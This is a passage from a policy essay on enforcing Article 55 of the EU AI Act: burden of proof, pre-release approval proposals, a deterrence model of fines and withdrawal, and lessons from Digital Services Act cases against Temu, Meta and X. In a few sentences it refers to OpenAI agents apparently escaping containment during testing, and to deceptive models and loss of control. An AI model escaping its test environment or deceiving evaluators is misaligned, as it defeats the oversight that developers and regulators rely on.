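The Commission can punish a developer for a poor risk assessment without showing that the model is dangerous, but it can't require mitigation on that basis alone. For example, it could fine a developer €50 million for never testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons, and the developer could keep selling the model unchanged.

The less a provider tests its model, the less evidence the Office has to substantiate a concern. If a provider tests thoroughly and finds a problem, the Office can request the results and follow up with an evaluation, but if the provider skips the test, the Office has to discover the problem itself. The fine for a poor assessment is meant to cancel the advantage of skipping tests, which it can do only if it is large and likely enough.

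The Commission might also try to limit supply until the provider has done the missing test. It could argue that a restriction is "necessary and appropriate" if nobody can judge the risk because the provider never tested for it. That argument seems reasonable for a new model with strong scientific abilities, especially if the test would take only a few weeks. It seems much weaker for a model that people have used for a year without any sign of the danger.

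### Providers outside the Code

Article 55(2) puts more of the burden on providers that have neither signed an approved code nor followed a harmonised standard. They "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission promised the Code's signatories "streamlined compliance" in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

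A provider outside the Code has to show that its methods are adequate, not that its model is safe. For example, it might use its own procedure for deciding when a model's hacking ability makes it too dangerous to release. It would have to explain the procedure, give evidence that it works and perhaps compare it with the Code's, but it wouldn't have to prove that no customer could ever use the model to break into a bank.

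The provider also doesn't have to wait for the Commission to agree before releasing the model. Article 55(2) sets no date for the demonstration and doesn't make release depend on the result. The Commission could take months to assess the provider's explanation, or never reach a conclusion, while the model is on sale.

It's less clear who wins if the two sides still disagree when the Commission wants to impose a fine. The Commission could argue that "shall demonstrate" creates a separate duty, so a provider that fails to convince it has broken the law. Competition law offers some support for this, since a company that wants an exemption for a restrictive agreement has to prove that the agreement qualifies. The provider would reply that the Commission can't punish it without proving what was wrong with its methods. A court would probably take a middle position, requiring the provider to put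 forward a reasoned case with evidence and the Commission then to identify the flaw. A provider that submitted nothing, or only general assurances, would lose on either view.

### Approval before release

EU medicines law puts all three burdens on the company. A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU has to show that its benefits outweigh its risks, and submits laboratory results and clinical trials to the European Medicines Agency. The agency's experts assess the evidence, and the Commission decides whether to authorise the medicine. If the evidence is inconclusive, patients normally can't buy the medicine. However, the Commission can grant a conditional authorisation on less complete data when the need is urgent, as it did for the first Covid-19 vaccines.

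In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose something similar for the most powerful AI. Regulators would choose the categories of risk and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, and developers would have to show that their activities stay below it. They suggest, as an illustration, 1 in 100,000 for a global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, and the same for widespread loss of control. They cite nuclear power, where American regulators expect reactor designs to limit core damage to less than once in 10,000 years.

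Developers would use three kinds of technical evidence:

- how the model behaves, including under adversarial testing;
- what happens inside it, for instance whether the developer's tools can tell a deceptive model from an honest one that gives identical answers;
- how the developer built it, ideally with mathematical guarantees.

They would also have to show good information security, a strong safety culture and the ability to respond to emergencies. The paper suggests borrowing from nuclear inspections, in which outside experts interview staff and review past decisions.

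The proposal covers development as well as deployment. This difference from the AI Act matters because the July incidents happened during testing. Under the proposal, OpenAI would have had to show that it could contain its agents before running the experiment, and there would now be no dispute about whether the research exclusion applied.

The numerical thresholds look much harder to apply. To show with 95% confidence, from testing alone, that a safeguard fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure. The result would only apply to attempts like those in the test, and attackers look for unusual ones. The probability that a model contributes to a biological attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, what equipment they can get and whether the police catch them. AI developers have nothing comparable to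 the known failure rates of pumps and valves that reactor designers use in their calculations. The paper also gives no time period for its thresholds. If a model is on sale for only six months, a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year is stricter than 1 in 100,000 over the model's lifetime.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge much of the technical difficulty. In 2024 they knew of no finding from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Developers have since used such tools in their safety reviews, but still can't turn the results into a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster. A supporter of the proposal could answer that this uncertainty should count against the developer, and that nobody should release a very powerful model if nobody can show it is safe. That follows if the possible harm is catastrophic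 and irreversible, but it's harder to accept for a model that is only slightly more capable than five others already on sale.

There are other good arguments against requiring approval. Developers update models much more often than drug companies change a medicine, so either the regulator would have to approve each update or some updates would escape review. Officials may be too cautious, because they will be blamed if a model they approve later causes a disaster, while few people notice the benefits lost to a long delay. Delay can also reduce safety. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, European hospitals would have to wait for it while attackers elsewhere could already use it. And an office with a few dozen safety staff might just approve paperwork, which would give the public more confidence than the evidence justified.

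Regulators can also miss risks when they approve a product. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its first approval, because a longer trial had confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks. Medicines regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval, and an AI regulator would have to do the same.

The law can also make a company wait without making it prove anything. Under EU merger rules, companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and can't complete the deal until the Commission clears it. But to block the merger, the Commission has to show that it would harm competition, and if the Commission misses its deadline, the merger can go ahead. A similar rule for AI might give the Office 30 days to test a new model before release, and let the provider launch it if the Office found nothing serious. This would avoid asking developers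 for proof they can't provide, and would let the Office act before anyone could download an open-weight model. Thirty days wouldn't be enough to find every danger, and the Office would need more staff to use the time well.

The AI Act requires outside approval for some high-risk systems. Their makers will need a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation that must be independent of the maker and the operator (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Most makers of high-risk systems, however, will be able to do the assessment themselves.

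### Whether skimping on safety pays

Without approval before release, the AI Act has to make careful self-assessment worth the provider's while. A simple model shows what that takes. Suppose a company can gain an amount G by skimping on its risk assessment. The chance that the Commission catches it and fines it is p, and the fine is F. If it's caught, there is also a chance q that the Commission withdraws the model, which costs the company L in lost profit from EU sales. Skimping is a bad bet only if:

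p × (F + q × L) > G

In this hypothetical example, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion saves €20 million on testing and earns €100 million by launching two months early, a gain of €120 million. The maximum fine is €600 million. Without the threat of withdrawal, the chance of being caught and fined has to exceed 120/600, or 20%, to deter the developer. If withdrawal is certain to follow and costs another €400 million, the chance only has to exceed 120/1,000, or 12%. But if the developer puts the chance of withdrawal at one in ten, the threshold is 120/640, or about 19%, so the threat has hardly any effect.

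The fine would probably be lower than the maximum. If it were the same share of turnover as Google's fine of July 2026, it would be about €60 million in this example. The table shows how likely a fine would have to be to make skimping unprofitable.

| Fine | No withdrawal | 10% chance of withdrawal | Certain withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 million | 20% | 19% | 12% |
| €200 million | 60% | 50% | 20% |
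| €60 million | Skimping always pays | Skimping always pays | 26% |

A credible threat of withdrawal therefore matters most when fines are small. If the fine is €60 million and withdrawal is unlikely, the company would gain from breaking the rules even if the Commission caught every violation.

Delay weakens the fine further. If the company pays €600 million four years later and discounts future costs at 10% a year, the fine is worth about €410 million when the company decides whether to comply, and the chance of a fine needed to deter it rises from 20% to 29%. Growth in turnover could raise the fine, because the maximum depends on turnover in the year before the Commission's decision. Delay weakens the threat of withdrawal even more, since the company may have replaced the model by then and have little left to lose.

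The chance of a fine also depends on both the Office noticing the problem and the Commission proving it. If the Office noticed 40% of poor assessments and the Commission could prove negligence in half of those cases, a poor assessment would have a 20% chance of leading to a fine. It's fairly easy to notice from the documents that a test is missing, but much harder to notice that a company ran the test with little effort to bring out the model's abilities. Fines may therefore encourage companies to run all the expected tests without doing them well.

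The model leaves out several reasons for a company to be careful. A disaster could ruin its reputation or lead to lawsuits, and many people who work on AI safety want to avoid causing one. For some developers, these reasons probably matter more than the fine. The model also explains little about honest mistakes, because a company that believes its assessment is good doesn't think it is skimping.

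In 1982, the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own safety rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them is an offence. The company's internal inspectors would have to tell the regulator if management overruled them. The AI Act only partly resembles this. Signatories of the Code write their own safety frameworks, but the Commission doesn't have to approve them, and it is left to whistleblowers to tell the Office when a safety team is overruled.

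In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite developed the idea that a regulator should normally start with persuasion and move to harsher sanctions if a company doesn't cooperate. They argued that persuasion works better when the company knows the regulator has severe sanctions and is willing to use them.

The empirical evidence broadly supports this. King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the American chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members, apparently because the programme didn't punish companies that joined and did little. Short and Toffel (2010) studied American factories that had committed to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Factories were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors,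 but also if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through.

This suggests the AI Office should check all companies often and threaten only those that have already failed a check. Inspections may be less effective for AI, though, because a model's danger is harder to measure than pollution.

### The record of the Digital Services Act

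The Commission has been enforcing a similar system since August 2023 under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The largest online platforms must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks from their services and then mitigate them (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). As with AI models, the companies write the assessments and the Commission checks them.

On 28 May 2026, the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for poorly assessing the risk that sellers would use it to offer illegal products. The European Commission (2026) called the failure to assess risks properly "a particularly serious infringement". *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen as saying the assessment "underestimates concrete risks, lacks specificity, is not grounded in solid evidence". Jahangir sees a wider shift in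 Brussels towards examining how platforms justify their assessments as well as the harm that follows.

The Commission did not reach a preliminary view on the sales themselves until November, when it warned Temu for failing to stop the sale of illegal and unsafe products (Euronews, *EU warns Temu over failing to stop sale of illegal and unsafe products*, 2026). The Temu case therefore confirms that the Commission can punish a company for a bad assessment before deciding whether the company did enough about the danger.

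But the Commission had plenty of evidence of danger. The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln* reports that the Commission used Temu's own risk reports, its replies to two information requests, submissions from third parties, and data from customs and market surveillance authorities. Those authorities had found high rates of non-compliance in the products they tested. The Commission could say what Temu had underestimated because others had bought and checked the goods. Nobody in the EU routinely runs such checks on AI models. Without its own evaluation, the AI Office might be able to show that a developer's risk assessment was vague, but not that it was wrong.

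The case was also slow. The fine came almost two years after the Commission's first information request, sent in June 2024. The Commission opened proceedings that October and issued preliminary findings in July 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*. Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* reports Temu's objection that the fine concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and didn't reflect its current systems. An AI developer could make that objection more strongly, since it would probably have replaced the model several times in two years.

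The fine didn't immediately produce a better assessment either. In October 2026, the Commission accepted an action plan in which Temu promised a risk analysis tailored to its platform and "reliable metrics" for judging whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu then had four months to produce an interim assessment. If it takes the full four months, the Commission will have waited about 32 months from its first request.

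Meta's case raises more doubt about whether investigations improve assessments. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the Commission took the preliminary view that Meta hadn't properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and said this risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. The Commission had opened proceedings in April 2024, so Meta must have written most of those reports while under investigation. Meta can still contest the findings, but if they're right, neither the reporting duty nor the investigation was enough to make the company deal with the problem.

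Christoph is more positive about the DSA, arguing that the early proceedings led platforms to take compliance more seriously even though none produced a fine in the first year. Christoph gives no examples of what the platforms changed, but the effect may well exist, since companies rarely announce that fear of a regulator made them improve something. The record so far shows that the Commission will punish poor assessments, but not that other platforms now write better ones.

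Temu's fine was the second under the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*. The first, €120 million against X in December 2025, came about 28 months after the Commission began enforcing the DSA. The Commission's powers over AI models began in August 2026, so the same delay would put the first fine for a model around December 2028. The AI Office might be faster because it has already asked about specific incidents, but it has less experience and fewer staff than the DSA team.

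The DSA also gives outsiders more chance to check a company's work, because it requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Article 55 requires neither, although the Code calls for signatories to use outside evaluators in many cases. But the Commission can remove an AI model from the market much more easily than it can ban a platform. Peers describes the DSA's threshold for a ban as very high, since essentially the platform has to refuse to remove illegal content and a court has to be involved. In the deterrence model, this difference should make the threat of withdrawal more believable for AI, at least once the Commission has used the power.

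In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines, so OpenAI has to assess the risks of the service under the DSA as well as those of the underlying models under the AI Act. The Commission may be able to compare the two assessments. If OpenAI described a danger in one and ignored it in the other, it would need to explain the omission.

### How soon to use the powers

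In July 2026, researchers, civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament sent an open letter to Virkkunen and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. According to The Next Web, they urged the AI Office to use its powers actively, as soon as concerns arise. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, reports that the signatories include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio also sits on the scientific panel that advises the Commission.

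Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". The deterrence model supports this, because companies don't know how likely a fine or withdrawal is and will guess from what the Commission does first. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told The Next Web that companies should prevent harm, not just correct it afterwards. A fine after a disaster like a pandemic would be almost worthless.

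The Office prefers to start with talks, and a Commission official told Soares that it intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. This has advantages. A developer may be more willing to share a worrying early result if it expects advice rather than a fine. Talks can also lead to a fix within days, while the model is still in training. And losing a badly prepared first case in court could do lasting damage by showing every developer how little the Commission can prove.

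The weakness of dialogue is that the provider has the benefit of the doubt until the talks end. If the Office spends four months discussing safeguards it suspects are poor, customers use the model for those four months. The Office could set itself a deadline, giving a provider, say, three weeks to answer a serious safety concern informally before it sends a formal request or begins an evaluation.

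The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the Office can use its powers early without fining companies early. Requests and evaluations require much less proof than a fine, and they raise the chance of catching a company that skimps on its assessment. The Office could even choose some models for testing at random, as tax authorities do with audits. If it tested one in four major releases and recognised every careless assessment, the chance of detection would be 25%, above the 20% in the illustration. In practice, it would miss some. It would also have to give reasons for each request for access, but investigating systemic risk in a model legally classified as having systemic risk should usually be reason enough.

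Industry has mostly argued that the duties are already too heavy. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the Act (Kroet, 2025). They wanted time for "reasonable implementation" and further simplification of the rules. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules, but not those for general-purpose models.

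The companies' complaint about timing was reasonable. The Commission published the Code only weeks before the duties began, and it's unfair to punish a company for failing a standard that nobody has defined. Cost is also a serious objection for smaller developers. Safety tests costing €5 million would take 0.025% of turnover at a company with €20 billion, but 5% at one with €100 million. The cost objection is weaker for Article 55 than for the rest of the Act, since few companies train models above the threshold and those that do already spend heavily on computing. It would be much stronger if the EU required every developer to prove its model safe before release.

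A narrower change would shift the burden of proof only after something has gone wrong. If a model had escaped its test environment or an evaluation had found a serious weakness, its provider would have to show that it had fixed the problem before releasing a successor in the EU. The provider would know exactly what it had to prove, and companies with a good record could carry on as before. The Commission might achieve some of this through binding commitments, but a general rule would need new legislation.
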